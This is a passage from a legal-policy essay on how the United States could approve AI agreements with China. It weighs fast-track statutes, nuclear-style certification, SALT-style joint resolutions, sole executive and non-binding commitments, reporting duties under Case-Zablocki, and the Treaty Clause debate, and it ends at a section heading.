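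Despite the ban on amendments, Congress can change an agreement by bargaining before the bill arrives. President George H. W. Bush signed NAFTA in December 1992, but Congress voted on it only after Bill Clinton had negotiated side agreements on labour and the environment. Trump signed NAFTA's replacement, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in November 2018, and House Democrats then held out for stronger labour enforcement and other changes. After the three governments revised the text, the House passed the bill by 385 to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10. The revision came so late that Congress did not receive the new text before members introduced the bill, and it held no mock markup.

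Foreign governments cannot fully rely on the timetable either, because each house can change its own rules by majority vote. In April 2008 President George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia against the wishes of House leaders. The House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable, and Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011. In September 2025 the House also voted 213 to 211 to block a fast procedure for ending Trump's emergency tariffs, according to Roll Call's *House Rules Committee moves to protect Trump’s tariffs from congressional disapproval* (2026).

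Fast track for trade lapsed in July 2021, and it had already lapsed twice before, for about eight years each time. Democrats will control both houses from January, and LeClercq (2026), in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, argued that they would need to do more than take back power over tariffs. But even a renewed trade statute would not obviously cover a cap on training, so Congress would have to write a separate one for AI. A fast-track act for the testing agreement might contain:

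- objectives, such as common tests for models above a stated compute threshold, equal access for each side's auditors, and protection for trade secrets and for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- a duty to brief named committees during the talks and to publish the draft before signing;
- a deadline for a yes-or-no vote on one bill that both approves the agreement and obliges American developers to take part;
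- an expiry date, and a way for either house to withdraw the fast procedure if the president ignores the objectives.

A fast-track act would itself need 60 votes in the Senate if opponents filibustered it, because it is an ordinary bill. The 2015 act passed the Senate by 60 to 38 and the House by 218 to 208. Supporters of an AI version would need 60 senators before anyone had seen an agreement. Those votes could be easier to win, because senators would be approving a procedure and a list of aims, or harder, because sceptics would have to give up their right to amend a text that did not yet exist.

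A president might welcome the need for a later vote. Hathaway cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a negotiator free to accept anything may struggle to hold a position, because the other side expects concessions. American negotiators could tell their Chinese counterparts that Congress would never pass a bill without, say, equal inspection rights. Hathaway has proposed extending fast track well beyond trade, partly for this reason.

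### Fixed terms and a waiting period, as used for nuclear power

Nuclear cooperation follows a different procedure. An American company can export a reactor or its fuel only to a country that has an agreement with the United States under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Congress listed in the statute the terms such an agreement must include. For example, the partner must promise not to use the material for weapons, to guard it properly, and not to pass it on or reprocess it without American consent. Some terms apply only to countries without nuclear weapons.

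The president negotiates on that basis and sends Congress the text, with an assessment of the risk that the agreement will help spread nuclear weapons. The original law let an agreement take effect after 30 days. Congress now has 30 days for consultation and another 60 for formal review, counting only periods when it is in session. If Congress does nothing, the agreement takes effect. But if the president has exempted the agreement from one of the required terms, both houses have to approve it.

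Congress can stop a section 123 agreement that meets the terms by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto the resolution and would presumably do so to save his own agreement. Opponents would then need two thirds of each house to override the veto, so 34 senators, the same number that can defeat a treaty, would be enough to save the agreement.

Congress used to have a stronger check, because many statutes let one or both houses cancel an executive action without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled these "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) found in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* that Congress responded in many cases by deleting the veto and leaving the president's authority to make agreements in place. The section 123 procedure at least preserves a waiting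 period and a fast vote.

The United States has made two of these agreements with China, and Congress added conditions only to the first. Reagan's government signed that one in July 1985, when American officials suspected China of helping Pakistan to develop nuclear weapons. Congress could have let it take effect unchanged, but passed a joint resolution that approved it and barred nuclear exports until the president certified, among other things, that China was meeting American non-proliferation conditions. No president did so until Clinton in January 1998, so exports under the agreement were barred for twelve years. Obama submitted a replacement in April 2015. Congress passed no resolution on it, and it took effect that October for 30 years.

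Congress applied the same idea to digital evidence in the CLOUD Act of 2018. The law lets the executive make agreements under which police in each country can request data directly from technology companies in the other. American officials must certify that the partner country meets a detailed list of criteria, including strong legal protections for privacy and civil liberties, and must renew the certification periodically.

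A similar AI statute would suit the testing agreement, especially if the United States wanted to sign it with a dozen countries over several years. Congress could require each partner to keep American companies' secrets, accept American auditors on the same terms as its own, and have a law that obliges developers to test models above a given compute threshold. Officials would send each agreement to Congress with an assessment of the partner's record, and the agreement would take effect after 90 days unless Congress objected. Each certification might expire after five years.

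Nuclear exporters want section 123 agreements because they cannot sell without them, whereas a testing agreement would mostly bring AI developers new obligations. Congress would also have to write those obligations into the statute from the start or leave a regulator to write them, because 90 days of congressional silence would be a weak basis for making a company open its models to foreign auditors.

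### A single vote on a finished text, as used for SALT I

The closest precedent for approving a training cap by statute comes from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and on submarines for five years while the two sides negotiated a more permanent agreement.

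Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, Nixon could not commit the country to limit its armaments without either a treaty or further legislation. He sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate, which consented in August by 88 to 2, and the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution.

The joint resolution was more contested than its final Senate vote suggests. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers, including about 1,600 for land-based missiles against 1,054 for the United States. The administration replied that the United States was ahead in bombers and in missiles carrying several warheads. Senator Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat, wanted to prevent a permanent agreement from repeating the imbalance. His amendment urged the president to seek a future treaty that did not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The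 Senate adopted it 56 to 35 and then passed the resolution 88 to 2. The House accepted the change, and Nixon signed the resolution at the end of September.

The Jackson amendment did not change the text of the Interim Agreement, so Nixon did not have to renegotiate it with Moscow. The amendment was a request to the president about the next negotiation, and whether Congress could have made it an order is a separate constitutional question. It still had political influence because the same senators would probably have to vote on the next agreement. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal overall ceilings at Vladivostok in 1974.

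An AI agreement could be divided in the same way. A treaty might set up lasting arrangements for inspections and settling disputes, while a joint resolution approved a training cap for two or three years. The short term would reassure senators who feared a permanent limit, and it would suit AI because any fixed cap soon goes out of date. Senators might use a modern Jackson amendment to ask that no later agreement allow China more training compute than the United States.

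A training cap would differ from the 1972 missile freeze in two important ways. The missiles belonged to the two governments, so Nixon could carry out the freeze by giving orders to the armed forces. A training cap would restrict private companies, so the measure approving it would also need to ban training runs above the limit, set penalties and give inspectors a right of entry. That would make it a major regulatory bill, with more provisions to amend and more industries interested in amending them. The vote would also be closer. In 1972 nearly every senator accepted the freeze, and they argued mainly about what should follow it. A training cap would need 60 Senate votes just to end debate, since no fast-track statute covers it. Since 1972 the Senate has also declared that it expects significant arms limits to be submitted as treaties.

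### Old statutes and new agreements

In all three models, Congress knows roughly what it is approving. But for many other U.S. agreements, officials cite a broad statute passed decades ago by members who probably never imagined such agreements.

According to Hathaway, this happened through laws that each gave away only a little power, and the loss to Congress appeared long after most of the members who had voted for them were gone. Taking the power back is difficult because a president can veto the repeal. Bradley and Goldsmith (2017), in *Does Congress Care That the President Controls International Law?*, largely accepted her account but questioned whether Congress minds. They suggested that Congress may lack the staff to monitor presidents or may be satisfied with what they have done.

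The three scholars later measured the problem together, using 5,689 memos they obtained by suing the State Department under the Freedom of Information Act. In the memos, which covered 1989 to 2017, the department told Congress what legal authority it was relying on for each agreement. The scholars' research team spent two years reading the cited laws. About 44 percent of the memos cited a law that expressly allowed the executive to conclude international agreements of some kind. Another 32 percent cited a law that gave weaker authority, such as permission to negotiate, give aid or cooperate with other countries. In 17 percent, the cited law gave no plausible authority for any agreement, and most of the rest cited only the Constitution.

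Even statutes that expressly authorized agreements could be vague. Of these, officials cited the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 most. It now runs to 285 pages, and they often cited the whole act without naming a section. They used it for agreements on radar data, South African health care and rebuilding Honduras after a hurricane.

These figures do not show that a sixth of the agreements were illegal, because the researchers judged only the laws that officials had cited, and a better one may sometimes have existed. Three quarters of the memos in the weakest group also cited the president's constitutional powers, which may have been enough for those agreements. The researchers examined 93 agreements from the strongest group in detail and found only three for which the cited law offered no support. They did not judge whether the agreements were good policy. Broad statutes also have a practical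 defence, since Congress could hardly debate hundreds of minor agreements a year.

Science and technology agreements are the most relevant to AI, and the legal authority cited for them is among the weakest. Only 13 percent of the 551 agreements on science, space and technology cited express authority. Officials often relied on a 1978 law in which Congress endorsed technology agreements as part of foreign policy and made the secretary of state responsible for overseeing them. Hathaway and colleagues read it as permission to negotiate agreements, but not clear permission to conclude them. A president who wanted a testing agreement with China could cite the same law today, although Congress did not have audits of AI models in mind when it passed the law.

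The Obama administration tried something similar with the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which it signed in 2011. Officials first argued that the president could conclude it alone. When members of Congress objected, the administration argued instead that Congress had already implicitly approved the agreement in earlier laws on enforcing copyright. Many legal scholars rejected that reading, and the agreement never took effect.

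Since 2023 the State Department has had to publish a more detailed account of its legal authority for most agreements, which makes weak claims easier to spot. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that the department still relies on statutes more than any other source, and that some of those statutes do not mention making agreements. For example, the department relied on an existing treaty and a statute that appropriated the money for an agreement with Canada on compensation for flood control in the Columbia River Basin.

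Congress could prevent this when it writes an AI law. If a domestic safety statute told the Commerce Department to "cooperate with foreign governments" on testing, a later administration could cite that phrase as authority for a binding agreement, unless the statute said that it authorises none, or none without a further vote. An expiry date would be safer still, because the authority would end unless Congress voted to renew it, whereas repealing it would mean getting past a possible veto.

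## How far can a president commit the country alone?

A president can bind the United States to some international agreements without the Senate's consent or a statute, but no one has clearly defined which ones. Article II makes the president commander in chief and gives the president the power to receive ambassadors. State Department lawyers usually also cite a general power over the "conduct of foreign relations", but the Congressional Research Service notes that Article II never mentions such a power and that the courts have said little about what it covers. In reports published since 2023, the department has nonetheless relied on Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, an agreement on American forces in Ecuador, and agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information.

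The main Supreme Court cases concern old debts and property claims, so they are an awkward guide to an agreement about what companies may do in the future.

### The claims cases

Before 1918 a Russian company, the Petrograd Metal Works, deposited money with August Belmont, a New York banker. The Soviet government then nationalised the company and claimed everything it owned. In November 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet Union and, in an exchange of letters with its foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, took over the Soviet government's claims to such assets in the United States. The federal government sued Belmont's executors for the deposit, and the lower courts dismissed the case because confiscation was against New York's public policy.

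In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court ruled for the federal government. The justices treated the recognition of the Soviet Union, the new diplomatic relations and the transfer of claims as one transaction, which the president could complete without the Senate's consent. New York's policy could not override that transaction.

The Court considered the same letters again in *United States v. Pink* (1942). Louis Pink, New York's superintendent of insurance, held the remaining assets of a Russian insurer's New York branch, and the state courts had ordered him to pay its foreign creditors. The Supreme Court ruled that the federal government's claim took priority. Justice William Douglas wrote that agreements like Roosevelt's have "a similar dignity" to treaties under the Supremacy Clause, and called the power to settle claims that obstruct recognition a "modest implied power".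 After these two cases, a president could make a binding agreement that overrode state law, at least as part of recognising a foreign government.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) concerned a hostage deal, not the recognition of a foreign government. After Iranian militants took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, President Carter froze Iran's assets in the United States. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, sued Iran for about $3.4 million it said it was owed for work on a planned nuclear plant. Carter then won the hostages' release through a deal, mediated by Algeria, in which the United States promised to end such lawsuits and send the claims to a new international tribunal. Carter cancelled the court orders that tied up Iranian property, and President Reagan suspended the lawsuits.

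The Court upheld both steps, for different reasons. A 1977 statute on economic emergencies let Carter release the property. No statute expressly let a president suspend lawsuits, but presidents had been settling Americans' claims against other countries since the 1790s. Congress knew this and in 1949 had set up a procedure for distributing the proceeds. The justices took that history as evidence that Congress accepted the practice, but said they were not giving presidents a general power to settle claims.

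The last of these cases, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), went furthest in displacing state law. California had required insurers to disclose the policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and heirs collect. President Clinton had agreed with Germany on a compensation fund of 10 billion marks. In return, he promised that his government would tell American courts it wanted the fund to handle such claims, and would use its "best efforts" to persuade the states to respect that. The agreement did not expressly override state law, but the Court struck down California's law by five votes to four because it conflicted with the policy behind the agreement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that judges should not infer such a conflict when the agreement did not address state disclosure laws.

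Despite these cases, not every foreign-policy promise a president makes can override the states, as *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) showed. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the international court's ruling was not domestic law and that Bush could not make it so by himself.

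Bush's lawyers relied on the claims cases. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that those cases involved "a narrow set of circumstances", in which presidents settled civil claims under a long practice that Congress had knowingly accepted. Nobody could point to a similar practice of presidents telling state courts to reopen criminal convictions.

A president would have strong legal authority to settle claims over AI. Suppose a Chinese company's AI system damaged American hospitals' computers and the hospitals sued China. Under *Dames & Moore*, a president could probably trade those lawsuits for a compensation fund. The hotline agreement also looks safe, because it sets out when American officials are to contact Chinese ones, and presidents have made such agreements before. In June 1963 American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum creating the Moscow–Washington hotline, and it took effect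 the same day without a Senate vote.

The testing agreement would be harder for a president to make alone. A president could promise that federal testers would use agreed methods on any model a developer volunteered, provided Congress had paid for the testers. A promise that every developer would submit its models would have a weaker legal basis, because presidents have no long practice of setting rules for private research by agreement. A challenger would cite *Medellín* and argue that Congress had never accepted such a practice. The training cap has the same weakness, and it would also forbid conduct that American law now permits.

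### Agreements that existing law already satisfies

Some lawyers think a president has more freedom to commit the country alone when an agreement requires nothing that American law does not already require or allow. Their leading example is the Minamata Convention on Mercury, which requires its parties to ban new mercury mines, phase out products such as certain batteries and lamps, and control emissions from sources such as coal-fired power plants.

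The Obama administration signed and accepted the Minamata Convention on Mercury on November 6, 2013, without asking the Senate for consent or Congress for a statute. The State Department said the United States could meet its obligations under existing law, including the Clean Air Act and a 2008 act banning mercury exports. It added that the convention complemented those measures because mercury from other countries also reaches the United States.

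Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who was the State Department's legal adviser until early 2013, has given the best-known defence of this kind of agreement. In a 2017 essay, *Triptych's End*, he argued that lawyers should stop sorting agreements into treaties, congressional-executive agreements and sole executive agreements, because many modern agreements fit none of these categories well. He would instead ask how far Congress has approved the policy, which branch the Constitution makes responsible for the subject, and how much new legal obligation the agreement creates. The mercury convention does well on these questions. Congress had already chosen to cut mercury pollution, and the president was asking other countries to catch up.

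Critics, including Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, reply that authority to regulate at home does not include authority to make promises to other governments. Congress can lift a statutory ban on mercury exports, but once a president has promised other governments that the ban will continue, lifting it puts the United States in breach. The members who voted for the statute never agreed to that constraint. The argument would also let presidents join many other treaties alone, because federal statutes are broad enough to satisfy them. Supporters of the disability convention said that it too would need little or no new law. If that were enough, President Obama could have joined it without the Senate's consent after the Senate voted it down.

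Koh's approach can answer that last example, since a Senate defeat is evidence against congressional approval. It is less convincing when Congress has simply been silent on an agreement. No court has decided the question, and a challenger might struggle to show injury from an agreement that changed nothing at home.

For AI, this means that a domestic safety statute could help a president make an international agreement its sponsors never intended. Suppose Congress required developers to test their largest models and give the results to the Commerce Department. A president could then promise China that American companies would go on doing so, and claim that no further approval was necessary. Even if the statute said that it authorised no agreements, the president could still rely on Article II. To limit the president more firmly, Congress would have to prohibit making such an agreement without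 its approval. Congress has imposed this kind of prohibition before, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president who ignored it would be acting with presidential power at what Justice Jackson called its "lowest ebb".

None of this helps with the training cap today. No federal statute bans large training runs, so existing law does not satisfy the cap.

### Promises without legal force

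Presidents can avoid these arguments by making a commitment that is not legally binding. For every such commitment it has published, the State Department has said that Article II lets the president represent the country and choose "the form and manner" of its diplomacy. Courts have rarely had to consider this. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), a federal appeals court allowed the State Department to obtain promises from Japanese and European steelmakers to limit exports to the United States because the promises were unenforceable.

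The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how much a president can do through a political commitment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, including a 300-kilogram cap on its stock of low-enriched uranium for 15 years, and the United States and its partners lifted sanctions in return. The State Department described the deal as a set of political commitments, and no one signed it. Obama could carry out the American side because Congress had written most of the sanctions laws to let a president suspend the sanctions.

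Those waivers also gave Congress a way to intervene. Before the talks ended, it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The act covered any nuclear deal with Iran that committed the United States to take action, whether or not the deal was legally binding. Obama had to send Congress the full text and annexes, and he could not waive the statutory sanctions while members reviewed them. Congress had 30 days for the review, or 60 if the text arrived in the summer, as it did.

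Opponents needed a joint resolution of disapproval to stop the deal, and Obama could veto one. No resolution reached him, because opponents won only 58 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate in the Senate. Under the review act, 42 senators were enough to protect the deal, whereas approving it as a treaty would have taken 67 votes. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had earlier proposed that the Senate treat any deal as a treaty, but his amendment failed, 39 to 57.

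Congress could pass a similar act for AI. If a president wanted to relax export controls on advanced chips in exchange for Chinese limits on training, the act could require the president to submit the agreement's text and to keep the controls in place while Congress reviewed it. This would work because export controls, like sanctions, rest on powers that Congress delegated. Congress would have much less to withhold if the president offered only to share information.

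The Paris Agreement on climate change mixes binding and non-binding terms. It is a treaty under international law, and each party must prepare an emissions target, update it every five years and report on its progress. But the agreement does not oblige any country to meet its target. The targets are non-binding partly because of the Senate. In 1992 the Senate had consented to the agreement's parent treaty, the UN climate convention, and the Foreign Relations Committee had said it expected any later binding targets to come back for consent. Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without asking either house to approve it.

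A one-word change in the draft nearly upset this plan. On the last day of the talks in December 2015, American officials noticed that the text said wealthy countries "shall" take the lead by cutting emissions across their economies, where earlier drafts had said "should". The conference's staff restored "should" as a technical correction before delegates adopted the text.

An AI agreement on this model would make each government publish a training limit and report how it was enforcing it, but would leave the number to the government. A president could more plausibly join that alone. The limit would be worth much less, though. China could choose 10^25 FLOP one year and 10^27 the next, provided it filed its reports, and so could the United States. (President Trump later took the country out of both the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal.)

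### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The United States has already signed one AI agreement meant to be legally binding, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The United States took part in the negotiations as a Council observer and signed on the first day. The convention commits governments to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it contains no compute threshold or licensing system.

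Several of its terms made it easier for the United States to join:

- A government must apply the convention to its own agencies and to companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, it may choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures".
- The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.
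- Governments must provide legal remedies only so far as their existing international obligations require and their domestic legal systems allow.
- A federal country may limit its obligations to fit the division of power between its central government and its states.

Civil-society groups complained that the exemptions for companies and national security would leave out much of the AI that worried them. The same exemptions would have helped an American president argue that existing law was enough and that the country could join as it had joined the mercury convention. That argument would require showing which federal laws already covered each obligation, which is harder for broad principles than for a ban on mercury exports.

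President Biden left office four months later without ratifying the convention, and the United States has still only signed it. The Trump administration is unlikely to take it up. After the September 2026 summit with China, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

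### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The Trump administration has preferred informal understandings with China. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. In treaty practice, a protocol is often a binding supplement to another agreement, but Bessent seems to have meant something looser, since the two sides had not started talking.

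Officials held the first dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After the visit, each government published its own list of results. Both lists include the dialogue, intended "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

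The two lists do not match exactly. The American one, in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to that list, the two leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese one, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the name, said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Governments that mean to create legal obligations normally agree on one text, or at least on matching texts, and on what to call the subject.

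According to Xinhua's list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described this as a decision to accelerate work already under way. Whether the memorandum is binding will depend on how the two sides write it.

In a speech on November 10, before the next meeting, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a first step toward the testing agreement, but it would not oblige anyone to use those practices.

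Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Trump told reporters that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, reported in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi said that the countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI to prevent safety risks and keep it under human control.

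Bessent announced a more specific result on the same day as Trump. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and said in the same sentence that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first rule would cover a ship's defences using AI to shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, but the second might not, because that may not be a major military action.

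No published text shows which version the presidents meant. VOA reports that neither government included the understanding in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting does not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account of their meeting.

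The table gives the legal form that each understanding appears to have.

| Date in 2026 | Understanding | Public record | Apparent legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Launch an AI dialogue | Remarks by officials on both sides | Non-binding |
| September | Hold the dialogue and establish an incident channel | Separate written lists | Non-binding, unless a later text sets duties |
| September | Conclude a military memorandum on crisis communication | Chinese written list and press reports | A plan to make an agreement, whose form is still open |
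| November | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks | A plan to negotiate |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's remarks | Non-binding and apparently oral |

The last entry needs some caution, because an oral promise can bind a country. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to this promise. But Ihlen was answering a specific Danish request on behalf of his government, whereas Bessent was summarising a conversation between other people and used the word "should". China has not publicly confirmed his version. If China handed military decisions to an AI system, the United States could accuse it of bad faith but would struggle to prove that it had broken the law.

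Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A text signed there could change the legal status of any of these understandings.

### What Congress has a right to be told

Congress does not vote on agreements that a president makes alone, but it has required the executive to report them. It passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after members learned of military commitments that earlier presidents had made without telling them. The act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of each executive agreement within 60 days after it took effect.

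Congress rewrote the act in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must now report every month to the leaders of both parties in each house and to the two foreign-affairs committees. Each report must contain the texts of agreements that officials signed or otherwise finalised in the previous month, even if they have not yet taken effect, so Congress can see some agreements in time to object. The secretary must also describe the legal authority for each agreement in detail and publish the information within 120 days after the agreement takes effect.

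The larger change was that the act covered non-binding commitments for the first time, though only those it calls "qualifying". A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on American foreign policy. State Department officials judge this by considering, for example, whether the instrument matters to relations with another country, creates a new risk for the nation or interests Congress.

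It also qualifies if the chair or the ranking member of either foreign-affairs committee asks about it in writing. The ranking member leads the minority party's members on the committee, so the minority can trigger a report without winning a vote. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate committee used this power to ask for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The department included the diplomatic notes in its report the following month.

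The September incident channel should be reportable. It matters to relations with China, and members of Congress have shown interest in it. It also does not look like a military or intelligence arrangement, because Bessent's Treasury led the talks. If officials finalised a text in September, it belonged in the October report. The publication deadline is less certain, because the two governments had agreed to establish a channel and the 120 days begin only when the instrument becomes operative. If the channel opened on the day Xi left, the text could remain unpublished until late January 2027.

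The "joint guardrails" probably fall outside the reporting duty for now. The duty to send a text applies only once officials have finalised it, even though the act's definition includes instruments they have yet to negotiate. Trump described something he and Xi were "going to do", so the secretary of state has no text to send yet. Members can still write to the secretary and ask what Trump meant.

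The understanding on military decisions is the hardest to fit under the act, partly because it is oral. If it were a binding agreement, the act would require officials to put its substance in writing and send that to Congress. The act has no equally clear rule for non-binding oral commitments, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court might infer from this difference that Congress did not mean to require officials to write them down. The State Department's regulations do not appear to address the point either.

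Writing the understanding down would not solve the other problem. Congress exempted non-binding instruments that take effect or operate under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A rule about when commanders may rely on AI would operate through the armed forces, so Trump's lawyers could claim the exemption. Members of Congress might answer that the president made this promise himself, as part of his diplomacy. A non-binding memorandum between the two militaries would fit the exemption even more easily. A letter from a committee chair would not help in either case, because the exemption applies to the whole definition.

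If the administration reports the Shenzhen understandings, members of Congress may not learn much about their legal basis. The State Department has so far given only a stock sentence about Article II for non-binding instruments. For binding agreements that rest on Article II alone, it usually adds only a few words in brackets, even though the act requires it to explain its reliance on the president's powers.

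Congress could fix some of this with short amendments. It could require officials to write down oral commitments of either kind and narrow the military exemption so it no longer covered the president's promises. Members would then have a text to examine, but to stop a president from making the promise, they would still have to pass a law, probably over a veto.

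## Must limits on frontier AI go to the Senate as a treaty?

No American court has struck down an international agreement because a president sent it to both houses of Congress instead of seeking the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Lawyers still disagree about whether a president may choose freely between the two routes. The dispute hardly matters for a hotline agreement, but it matters more for a cap on AI training, which looks much like arms control. Senators have long insisted that arms-control agreements come to them as treaties.

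### The argument over the Treaty Clause

The two routes are "interchangeable" if simple majorities in both houses can approve any agreement that the Senate could approve as a treaty. The Treaty Clause is "exclusive" if the United States can make some agreements only with the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

Bruce Ackerman and David Golove (1995), in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?*, defended interchangeability after Congress approved NAFTA by ordinary votes. They argued that the Constitution sets out one way to make treaties but never calls it the only way to make binding agreements, so its text is open to either reading. More boldly, they argued that the public and its representatives changed the meaning of the Treaty Clause in the 1940s without formally amending it, in what they call a "constitutional moment". Many Americans had come to believe that the Senate helped bring on the Second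 World War by rejecting the Treaty of Versailles. The House voted for an amendment to end the two-thirds rule, while Presidents Roosevelt and Truman sent major postwar agreements to both houses. Senators passed these as ordinary legislation, which made the amendment unnecessary.

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, objected that this makes the Treaty Clause optional. The Constitution has its own amendment procedure, which nobody completed in the 1940s. In *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995), he argued that lawyers should not treat the procedures for making treaties or amending the Constitution as suggestions. He counted the Treaty Clause among the "architectural" provisions, which set up the structure of government and should keep the meaning they had in 1787. If presidents could always take the easier route, the two-thirds rule would offer no protection.

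Tribe thought only some agreements count as treaties, but he offered no general test for telling which, so officials can't easily follow his rule. He had earlier written, in his 1988 treatise, that it appeared settled that agreements backed by a joint resolution were "coextensive with the treaty power", though changing his mind doesn't make his later view wrong.

In *Against Free-Form Formalism* (1998), Golove offered a counterargument to each of Tribe's textual arguments, but conceded that the exclusive reading is plausible and that Americans had read the clause that way for about 150 years. He made a good case that the text does not settle the matter. That leaves practice as the guide, and presidents have used the two-house route thousands of times since the war.

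Practice does not support treating Senate treaties and agreements approved by both houses as fully interchangeable either. The UN Charter and the NATO treaty went to the Senate, as have the main human rights conventions, tax treaties and more than forty investment treaties. When senators blocked the Law of the Sea Convention, no president resubmitted it to both houses, although it probably had majority support in the Senate. This suggests that officials did not regard the two routes as equivalent.

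Other scholars divide the routes by subject. John Yoo's *Law as Treaties?* (2001) argued that Congress can approve agreements on matters it can already regulate, such as foreign commerce, but that agreements on anything else must be treaties. The treaty power reaches further than Congress's ordinary powers. In 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty, although lower courts had struck down a similar law passed without one. Yoo reasoned that if a statute could replace any treaty, Congress could escape the limits on its powers by simple majority.

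Under Yoo's approach, both houses of Congress could approve most of an AI agreement, because training and selling frontier models is commerce, which Congress could restrict without any foreign agreement. But in 2009 Yoo and John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, wrote in the New York Times that arms-control agreements have to be treaties. By that reasoning, a training cap would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate if it counted as arms control.

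The Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, has taken a middle position. *Whether Uruguay Round Agreements Required Ratification as a Treaty* (1994) concluded that both houses of Congress could approve the agreements that created the World Trade Organization, because Congress regulates foreign commerce, the president conducts foreign affairs, and the two had long made trade agreements together. The opinion did not endorse interchangeability, and it accepted that some other agreements might have to be treaties. It quotes Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who told senators in 1953 that the border between the routes was "undefined, and probably undefinable".

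The American Law Institute has become more cautious about whether a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve, can always replace a treaty. Its 1987 Restatement, a summary of foreign-relations law that judges often consult, reported a prevailing view that it could "in every instance". The draft chapter for the Institute's 2026 meeting, posted on The ALI Adviser, describes the extent to which agreements must go to the Senate as "unclear and contested". Oona Hathaway, one of the three scholars drafting the chapter, argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that both houses should approve nearly every agreement that now goes to the Senate alone, so a preference for treaties probably doesn't explain the change.

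### Why the courts have not settled it

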